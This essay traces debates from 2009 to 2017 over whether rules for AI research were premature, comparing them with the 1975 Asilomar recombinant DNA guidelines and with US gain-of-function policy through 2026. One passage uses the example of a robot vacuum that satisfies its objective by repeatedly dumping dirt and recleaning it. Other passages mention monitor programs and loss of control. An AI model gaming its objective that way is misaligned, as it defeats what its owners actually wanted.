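AI researchers had already had a chance to write their own guidelines. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and its 25 members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. AAAI asked the panel to consider, among many other things, "the value of formulating guidelines for guiding research". One of the panel's three focus groups was called "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines".

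Most of the members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009, eight years before AI researchers drew up a set of principles there. That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and wanted to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' report from 1975.

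They stressed that the resemblance ended there. The biologists had faced sudden progress and a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from outside the field, where books and films were promoting the "singularity", a predicted time when machines surpass human intelligence.

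The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about people losing control of AI systems on a large scale. The focus group on control wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were. David McAllester, who chaired the group, was less sure. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, reports him as saying that computers might outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually.

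The panel did recommend a good deal of research:

- **Control:** ways to work out and verify what a complex system might do, and a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could judge how likely one was
- **Everyday use:** protecting privacy, and building systems that explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly
- **Law and ethics:** who is liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm, and how people respond to machines that imitate emotion
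- **Crime:** defences against malicious software that learns about its victims and acts covertly

The panel was willing to act on crime before anyone had been harmed. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI in this way, but they wanted work on defences to begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts." Berg's committee had reasoned similarly in 1974, but it asked scientists to give up experiments, while the AAAI panel asked only for more research.

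The interim report contains no guidelines for AI research and no explanation of why the panel proposed none. The focus group's name had also been shortened to "Pace, Concerns, Control". The chairs wrote that the final report had not yet been issued, and AAAI's page on the study still lists only the chairs' interim report, some slides and a newspaper article.

The chairs also did not write that rules would be premature. The closest statement to that came about five years later, in slides for a talk. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the general feeling in 2009 that AI called for careful study "but no high urgency for immediate action." The panellists had thought the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. This is the objection to early rules that the risks are remote, and it relied heavily on AI continuing to progress slowly.

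### How opinion shifted by 2014

By the time of the slides, Selman reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear, after more than 50 years of attempts. Researchers had already built many planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that another system would supply perception, and they could now combine the two.

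The advance came from neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had moved on to other methods. The slow progress of earlier decades was therefore poor evidence about the next one, because the method already existed and mainly lacked enough computing power and data.

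Even so, if the panel had written rules in 2009, it might easily have regulated the wrong methods, because its members did not know which ones would succeed. Review boards would have had the same trouble. A board asked in 2010 to approve a neural network for recognising objects in photographs would probably have classed it as narrow AI, along with mail sorting, yet neural networks became the basis of general-purpose systems. An AI board would have had to predict where a line of research would lead, whereas a biologist could judge an experiment partly by where the DNA came from.

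Selman no longer thought the danger could be dismissed as remote, but he saw no consensus on what to do about it. Recombinant DNA experiments, by contrast, had posed immediate risks that physical containment had partly addressed. Biologists had at least known what kind of accident they were trying to prevent. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous systems. He preferred to add safeguards to the AI systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them. His reason for not restricting research was now that nobody knew how to do it well.

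Horvitz responded in 2014 by persuading Stanford University to host a programme that would study AI and report on it every five years for a century. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included loss of control among the programme's topics and asked what people might do in advance to make it less likely. But he also asked whether anxiety about it, "that some consider premature or erroneous", could slow or shut down valuable research. He expected missed opportunities to continue to outweigh the concerns, and he wrote that people were already dying because medicine was slow to adopt AI. A report every five years suits a field that changes gradually, but opinion among AI researchers had just shifted in about that time. The programme's committee could, however, order special studies between reports.

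### Kurzweil's argument that there was time

By late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned that AI might threaten human civilisation. Kurzweil answered them that December in Time, and this time he did use the 1975 Asilomar conference. With the implicit steps filled in, his argument was:

1. Biotechnology is perhaps a couple of decades ahead of AI, so its history is a guide to what AI developers can achieve.
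2. The guidelines that came out of the 1975 conference "have worked very well", with no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in 39 years.
3. AI developers can write similar guidelines, and some are already in place.
4. Human-level AI is still 15 years away by his own estimate, which was 2029, and several decades away by the median estimate of people in the field. Either way there is time to devise ethical standards.
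5. Therefore people can have the benefits of AI and keep its dangers under control.

Kurzweil's first premise, that AI in 2014 was where biotechnology had been two decades before, works against his conclusion. By about 1994, biologists had been working under the NIH guidelines for 18 years, so on his timetable rules for AI were nearly 20 years late. Perhaps he meant only that biotechnology had more medical successes, but in that case the gap doesn't show when rules are due.

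The second premise is weak because the rules may have had very little to prevent. The record was also less reassuring than Kurzweil suggested. Two months earlier, the U.S. government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research after accidents in federal laboratories. Kurzweil had earlier been more worried about biology. In 2000 he warned that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. His *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* called self-replicating biotechnology the most immediate danger and pointed out that a bioterrorist does not need a regulator's approval. Guidelines likewise restrain only the scientists who accept them, so even a perfect record among those scientists would be little evidence of how anyone else would behave.

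On the third premise, the Time essay gives only one concrete idea, which is that developers would define each AI program's mission and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use. Kurzweil described this as similar to the biologists' guidelines, but the biologists had done neither. Their rules depended on how dangerous an experiment might be, so a researcher with an admirable purpose still needed the right laboratory. Encryption might stop a thief from using an AI program, but it would not help if the program did harm while working for its rightful owner, and the accidents people feared in 1975 were of that sort.

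Kurzweil's safeguards are less like the 1975 rules than like a nanotechnology design he praised in 2000, in which tiny machines needed codes from a secure central server to copy themselves. He noted then that such a control was impossible in biology. A closer copy of the 1975 rules would have graded AI experiments by risk, kept the riskier ones on isolated computers and had a committee check these arrangements before the experiments began.

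The fourth premise is more plausible. Fifteen years is plenty of time to write guidelines, since the biologists took only three to get from the first letter of concern to the NIH rules. But the biologists started at once, while Kurzweil didn't say when AI should have its standards or who would be responsible for them. Twelve of his fifteen years had passed by December 2026. He also assumed that the deadline was human-level AI, but less capable systems can do damage too, as the AAAI panel had recognised when it discussed malicious software.

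Kurzweil was also reassured that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people, rather than just one or two. But it is much harder to restrain that many people with a letter than the small field Berg's committee wrote to. Kurzweil also cited the rules that followed the moratorium as a reason for AI researchers to carry on, without mentioning the moratorium itself.

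## The case that AI rules were premature, and the principles adopted anyway, 2015 to 2017

After Hawking's and Musk's warnings, several leading AI researchers said publicly that fears of superintelligent machines were decades or even centuries early. Two of them, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, ran laboratories that built AI and had sat on the AAAI panel of 2009. Some of those who called for patience thought it was too early even to study the danger, while others only opposed laws that treated AI as a single technology.

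### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 an interviewer asked Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, about the warnings. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he replied that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars, and it might be crowded and polluted centuries from now, but he thought nobody could do anything useful about that yet. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that."

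Ng had a technical reason for thinking it would take so long. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had by then been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He worried more that AI would put people out of work faster than industrialisation had.

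Ng mainly objected that the danger was too remote. But he also said he wouldn't know what to do about it, which is an objection that people know too little. If he was right about the algorithms, the second objection follows from the first, because nobody can test a precaution on a system that depends on ideas no one has had yet.

Ng was explaining his own choice of work and did not mention rules. In March 2016, he said he did not object to other people setting up committees to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). Still, if studying a danger is a waste of effort, writing rules against it is probably a bigger waste.

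One weakness of Ng's comparison with Mars is that he gave no reason to think dangerous AI would be as easy to foresee as overpopulation. A colony would fill up slowly and the colonists could count its inhabitants, so they would see overpopulation coming decades ahead.

### Etzioni's survey of AI researchers

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wanted the debate to rest on data. His institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. According to Inverse, 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60 percent, even though they had to answer only the multiple-choice questions.

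He then surveyed AI experts through AAAI, which sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. AAAI gives the title of fellow for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the only question. It gave the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, including original science and dealing with other people, and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

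| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review. He regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that standard 92.5 percent of the replies supported his view. According to the article's subtitle, few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

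This repeats the objection that the danger is remote, now with some evidence behind it. But the most popular answer covered any time 26 or more years away. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same answer as one who agreed with Ng that it was thousands of years away, though the two might have wanted very different things done in 2016.

In 2017, Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, made a broader case in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They thought runaway AI was still too speculative to justify slowing the whole field, even through researchers' voluntary limits. Their main objection was that rules would do more harm than they prevented. AI already helped doctors detect cancer and pilots avoid collisions, so they argued that holding back research would lead to deaths. They also doubted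 that any international rule could work when so many people in so many countries were doing the research.

They did support narrower measures. They wanted countries to pause the development of autonomous weapons while negotiating a ban on at least the fully autonomous kind. They also proposed "AI Guardians", separate programs that would keep other AI systems within set limits. For example, a driverless car might learn to speed from the traffic around it, and its guardian would hold it to the speed limit.

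### The Stanford panel on regulating "AI" in general

AI100, the hundred-year study that Horvitz had started at Stanford, issued its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. A panel of 17 experts, including Etzioni, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, leaving out military uses.

The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so soon. It saw no general-purpose AI either, since each application had taken years of specialised research. The panel too thought the danger was remote, but it considered only the next 15 years.

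Its main argument about rules, however, was that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary from one use to another. The Etzionis quoted this consensus with approval in Issues in Science and Technology. The NIH guidelines of 1976 covered one technique, and biologists knew whether they were using it. A rule for "AI" in 2016 would have applied to spam filters, chess programs and self-driving cars, which have few hazards in common.

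This argument is closest to the objection that people know too little to write good rules, but only part of it concerns timing. Researchers might learn which systems are dangerous, and a rule could then name those systems. But a law about AI in general would cover very different things under the same rules, however long people waited.

The panel preferred to leave regulation to the agencies responsible for each use. AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021), an online version of the 2016 policy chapter, cites the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI in medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of drones. The panel also noted that companies often build software from other companies' components, many of which are not made for a particular use. It did not want to hold every supplier to the standards for the most critical products, but it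 did not want unregulated components in those products either. It left this problem open. A general-purpose AI model is a component of this kind, and if agencies regulate AI by use, it is unclear which of them should examine the model itself.

The panel also warned that "inappropriate regulatory activity would be a tragic mistake" and that poorly informed rules might stifle innovation or drive it abroad. Its best evidence, in AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, came from a study of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. In Spain and France, which had strict and detailed rules, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. Germany and the United States set vaguer goals but required companies to be open about what they did and backed this with real enforcement. Companies there took more responsibility for privacy themselves. Five countries is a small sample, and the study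 supports flexible rules rather than no rules. The NIH guidelines are already fairly flexible, since institutions are asked to respect the guidelines' intent.

Five years later, in *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, the next AI100 panel accepted that rules covering all industries might bring more consistency on issues such as data use, but thought it was "still too early to formulate an informed policy" of that sort.

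Others rejected AI policy more bluntly, and Brundage and Bryson (2016) quoted two of them in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*. Andrew McAfee, co-author of a best-selling book on automation, thought it was "way too early for explicit AI policy", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was "much too early to think about regulation." Hassabis did accept some oversight, since he had made Google promise an AI ethics board as a condition of buying his company.

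Brundage and Bryson answered that governments already had AI policies, whatever they called them. The U.S. government paid for much of the research, several states had laws on driverless cars, and patent law affected which products companies developed. Policy includes funding and technical standards as well as restrictions, and it can matter most while a technology is young. This is a good reply to people who thought AI in general was too immature for policy, but not to Ng, who was talking about machines that did not exist.

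By late 2026 general-purpose models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Stanford's AI institute, summarizing AI100's third report, wrote that it described a technology that had "outrun both expectations and governance" (Stanford HAI, 2026). The fellows Etzioni surveyed were apparently right that superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would not arrive within ten years, but Ng's guess of hundreds or thousands of years looked much harder to defend.

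### Why Russell wanted to start early

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the 54 fellows who answered "more than 25 years." He was also one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, so he was surprised that Etzioni counted him among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it would be dangerous.

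Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. He had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

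An expert who doubts that a technology will come soon does not necessarily believe it will be safe. Dafoe and Russell compared AI with climate change, which people do not ignore just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. They also denied that worrying about AI meant overlooking its benefits, just as nuclear engineers can study meltdowns without overlooking the benefits of electricity.

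Their other argument was that experts can be badly wrong about timing. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that a field's leaders may get very little warning of a breakthrough. It does not show how often experts are wrong, and AI researchers had also made the opposite mistake of promising too much.

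Etzioni replied that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, and that "time will tell." He had a point, because Dafoe and Russell could not cite an observed case of a dangerous system. They argued that people might be unable to correct a machine more intelligent than those who set its objectives, which was a reason to investigate but gave a regulator little to write into a rule.

Russell had already helped to write an answer to Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to work on. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed dozens of projects. They drew on suggestions from people at a conference in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. The projects on making AI reliable fell into four groups:

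- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not behave badly anyway
- **Security:** preventing people from tampering with it
- **Control:** letting people correct it after it has started running

The difference between the first two matters because a system can be harmful even when a proof about it is sound. Such a proof has the form that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still cause harm if the real world does not match φ, or if ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, could satisfy the requirement by repeatedly dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. The owner should have asked for a clean floor.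 Researchers could study such mistakes in 2015 on the systems they had, and the results would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

Russell and his co-authors argued that the long-term projects were justified if the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks was more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire is enough reason to insure a house. This argument is persuasive for research, which was cheap compared with what companies were spending on AI. It is less persuasive for a moratorium, since few people would move out of their house because of a small chance of fire. They did not ask for a moratorium, or for guidelines like those of the biologists. In 2015, even some of the leading advocates of early action mostly wanted more research.

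They wanted it early because they expected it to take a long time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but said that making smarter-than-human systems safe would probably take "several decades of research and coordination effort", as with climate change.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was among those who wanted guidelines early. He argued in Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) that even vague and abstract guidelines would be better than nothing. Richard Loosemore, who dismissed MIRI's fears as incoherent, compared AI to aviation at a time when a few inventors were tinkering with flapping wings. If he was right, Soares was probably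 wrong about guidelines. Safety rules for flapping wings would not have helped the passengers of later aircraft, and they might have got in the way, as the early rules for molecular machines did by concentrating on runaway replicators. Research has less of this problem, because a paper that turns out to be irrelevant doesn't have to be repealed.

### How recombinant DNA differed from AI

MIRI also published Grace's study of the 1975 Asilomar conference. Before judging whether the conference had succeeded, she asked whether it was similar enough to AI safety work to be a useful precedent. Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had told her what made AI safety work look unpromising to him. Grace chose six features from that conversation and checked whether the biologists' effort shared them.

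| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | New organisms, but with hazards much like those of known germs | More novel, with possibilities such as government by non-humans |
| Concern among leading scientists | Leaders of the field organised the response | AI researchers rarely led it, and experts were more divided |
| Complexity of the prediction | Speculative, and drawing on several disciplines | About the same |
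| Whether the precautions had other uses | Few, apart from better laboratory habits | Some did and some did not |
| Chances to learn from mistakes | Few, because one mistake could be disastrous | Also few, and hard to compare |
| How early people acted | When the risky experiments were already possible | At least 15 years before they expected the danger |

The two cases were reasonably alike on several features, but Grace found a larger difference in the last feature. Everything the biologists restricted in 1975, including the experiments they deferred, seems to have been feasible already. David Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because the immediate ones gave them enough to do. Paul Berg remembered some discussion of the distant future, but it was about benefits. The participants also expected the risks to shrink as they learned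 more, so they had little reason to prepare for worse ones later.

The guidelines have lasted for decades, but Grace points out that the biologists wrote them for an immediate problem and were not planning decades ahead.

Grace's finding weakens the 1975 conference as a precedent for people who wanted AI rules in 2015. The biologists acted before anyone was hurt, but the dangerous experiments were already possible. A sceptic could fairly say that AI researchers should do the same and wait until someone can name an experiment that is both possible and risky. The conference is not evidence that earlier preparation works, though the finding doesn't show that it would fail. The biologists could also start late because they needed only three years to get from a letter of concern to binding guidelines, with most of their field depending on one funder, which AI researchers did not have.

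### An illustrative example of when it is too early

Whether it is too early for rules depends on at least four quantities:

- *H*, the number of years until the hazard arrives
- *B*, the number of years it takes to build the rules
- *W*, the years of warning, or how long before the hazard arrives people can see it coming
- *C*, the cost of the rules if they prove unnecessary

To have rules in time, people must start work on them within *H − B* years. If they wait for the warning before starting, the rules come *B − W* years after the hazard, or in time if *W* is at least *B*. The numbers below are invented.

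| Case | *H* | *B* | *W* | Latest safe start | Years without rules if people wait for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 3 | In 12 years | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 3 | In 32 years | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | In 3 years | 0 |

In case 1, the warning comes in year 17 and the rules are ready in year 25, five years after the hazard arrives. In case 2, the hazard arrives 20 years later, but if people wait for the warning, the rules are still five years late. Waiting is safe only in case 3, even though its hazard is the closest, because people can finish writing the rules between the warning and the hazard.

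The cost decides whether the gap is worth closing. Suppose that in case 1 there is a one in ten chance that the hazard is real, and that each year without rules would then do 100 units of harm, all of which the rules would prevent. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 × 100 = 50 units. Starting in time wastes *C* in the nine cases out of ten where there is no hazard, so it is the better choice if 0.9 × *C* is less than 50, which means that *C* must be below about 56. A reporting requirement might well pass this test when a moratorium would fail it. (This ignores the extra years of compliance if the hazard is real.)

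If *H* is in the hundreds, as Ng thought, 2015 was much too early for rules for any reasonable values of the other quantities. Most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed gave a less reassuring answer. If superintelligence is 30 years away and preparations take several decades, they would have to start roughly now to be finished in time.

The Stanford panel and Russell seem to have disagreed mostly about *W*. The panel expected AI to advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps", and people who see a hazard approaching gradually have time to respond. But the panel also granted that small improvements can occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". In Russell's story about Rutherford, *W* was close to zero. Neither side measured *W*, and it is hard to see how they could have.

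In practice nobody knows *H* either. If it could be anything from 10 to 40 years and *B* is 8, the work has to start within two years to be sure of finishing in time. A person can therefore believe that the danger is probably decades away and still think the work should begin soon.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Max Tegmark had helped to found, brought more than a hundred AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar. They discussed a long list of proposed principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of them supported. The result, the Asilomar AI Principles, has three parts:

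- **Research issues (5 principles):** Researchers should aim to create beneficial AI, and funders should pay for work on how to make it so. Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- **Ethics and values (13):** AI systems should be safe throughout their working lives, and people should be able to find out why one caused harm. Others cover privacy, human control, sharing the benefits widely and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.
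- **Longer-term issues (5):** People should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Systems that improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures", and superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

One of the longer-term principles was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there was no consensus. This left the dispute over timing open, so a person could sign whether they expected superintelligence in 20 years or 200.

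The 1975 statement had been much more specific than the 2017 principles. It listed experiments that nobody should do yet and set precautions for each of four grades of risk, and NIH soon made its proposals a condition of funding. The 2017 principles contained no request to postpone anything, no grades of risk and no equivalent of containment, and no funder made them a condition of funding.

The principle on systems that improve themselves came closest to a biosafety rule. But in 2017, engineers training a program to design better neural networks could not have told from the principle whether their program counted as improving itself, what measures would be strict enough, or whom to ask. A biologist who wanted to put bird DNA into *E. coli* in 1976 could look up the answers to the same kinds of questions.

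Some of this vagueness was unavoidable. As Grace had found, the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, while few people at Asilomar in 2017 could have named an AI experiment that was too dangerous to run that year. The 2017 participants also had less reason to be precise, because they could continue their research whatever they agreed. In 1975 a moratorium was in force, and scientists who wanted to get back to work had to agree on detailed terms. A threshold of 90 percent probably made the 2017 text vaguer, because people who agree that safety matters may disagree about any particular precaution.

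Hassabis signed the principles less than a year after saying it was much too early to think about regulation. The two positions were consistent, because the principles gave no regulator any power over his company.

Many organisations then published their own principles. AI100 counted at least 117 such documents from 2015 to 2020, most of them from companies. AI100's 2021 panel called these efforts laudable but thought company principles were of limited use unless they fit with oversight that governments could enforce.

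## How the biological model fared in biology, 2011 to 2026

While AI researchers were meeting at the site of the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists were finding the conference's approach hard to apply to newer work. Recombinant DNA had been a fairly easy case, because most of the experiments turned out to be harmless and NIH paid for nearly all of them. Two later cases were harder. When virologists studied what would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals, the experiment could succeed only by making the virus more dangerous. And when a scientist in China edited human embryos and let them develop into babies, he broke a rule that nearly all his colleagues supported but could not enforce.

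### The bird flu papers and a 60-day pause that lasted a year

In late 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model how flu spreads among people. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the teams were looking for genetic markers that would help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. The worry was that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the papers to make it.

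The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the U.S. government on dual-use research. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication. The board first advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself and recommended publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers came out that year.

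The viruses already existed by the time the board saw the papers, so it could discuss only how much of the papers to publish. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of a publicly funded project after submission because of dual-use risk. The board had recommended a review process for dual-use research in 2007, but the government did not adopt one until 2012.

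In January 2012, while the journals were still waiting, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their research as safe and important but wanted to allow time for public debate. The moratorium bound only the people who signed it, and they alone decided when to end it. They extended it to a year, then ended it, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming the research and others nearly had.

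The moratorium of 1974 had been similarly narrow, but Paul Berg's committee had asked for restraint before anyone made the organisms that worried it.

### Who had to comply, and who decided

After 2012, the government tried to review such research before funding it. The table shows how the main measures up to 2026 would apply to a ferret experiment like Kawaoka's, funded by the federal health department.

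| Measure | Who had to comply | Who decided | What would have happened to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, January 2012 | The researchers who signed | The same researchers | A halt of one year |
| Health department framework, February 2013 | Applicants for the department's money | Officials above the agency giving the grant | Funding possible on seven conditions |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Anyone seeking federal money for such work on flu, SARS or MERS viruses | The White House, though agency heads could grant waivers | No funding unless the work was urgent |
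| Second health department framework, December 2017 | Applicants for the department's money | The department, advised by a review group | Funding possible after review |
| Government-wide policy, May 2024 | Anyone seeking federal money | High-level reviewers in the government | Funding possible if the benefits justified the risk |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Anyone with federal money | The president | Suspension |
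| Government-wide policy, July 2026 | Anyone with federal life-science money | Funding agencies, advised by one independent body | No federal funding |

The government had also adopted a broader dual-use policy in March 2012, which covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result. It would have applied to the ferret experiments. Epstein complains that it set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for research with much smaller risks.

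The framework of February 2013 was stricter. Applicants had to show that the question mattered to public health, that no safer method could answer it and that they could manage the risks. They also had to show that the virus could arise through natural evolution, a condition Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers the most important of the seven. Studying a virus early could help people prepare if it might evolve anyway, but if it almost certainly would not, the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it.

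### The funding pause and the few projects reviewed after it

In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents, including shipments of live anthrax bacteria that staff believed were dead. None involved altered pandemic viruses, but they showed that even the government's best laboratories made mistakes. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable for such an assessment to be accurate.

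That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security." The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. In the meantime the National Academies held two symposia, a contractor analysed the risks and benefits, and the advisory board made recommendations. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It had lasted more than three years, compared with seven months for the recombinant DNA moratorium.

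The new framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent and that were likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. It did not cover pathogens collected from nature, however dangerous.

Very few projects seem to have gone through this review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system five years later and obtained the records of the two reviewed awards for making such pathogens more transmissible. The low number of reviews is poor evidence that dangerous research was rare, because the funding agencies chose which proposals to refer, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the department had no assurance it was seeing all the ones it should.

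### From review to prohibition, 2024 to 2026

The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much more heated. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the policy of May 2024 partly to concern about U.S.-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. The policy expanded the number of studies that needed special review, though less than an earlier proposal would have. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky projects. Epstein was unhappy that the policy had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle.

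The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, scientists disagreed about the order, and several thought its wording was vague enough to stop fairly safe studies with large benefits. The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late, but the suspension was to continue until agencies issued their guidance and set up the new review body.

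NIH's director called the 2026 policy the first explicit federal prohibition on high-risk life sciences research (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Earlier policies were mostly based on whether an experiment's benefits justified its risks. The new policy covers any biological agent, whereas the 2012 dual-use policy covered only those on a list. Scientists who find during a project that their work may meet the definition of banned research must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Work done entirely on a computer is exempt unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions. A federal grant can therefore fund the use of AI to design a dangerous virus, but the policy applies as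 soon as the scientist proposes to build it.

### Vague standards, self-review and private money

Much of the criticism of these policies concerns the wording that determines which projects get reviewed. The 2017 framework applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen, and GAO objected that the department had never said how likely that had to be. Two agencies could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it. The 2026 policy is clearer on this point. Its test is whether experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. But review also depends on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences", and a scientist may have little idea how a reviewer will judge that. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen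 Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says the policy might turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it.

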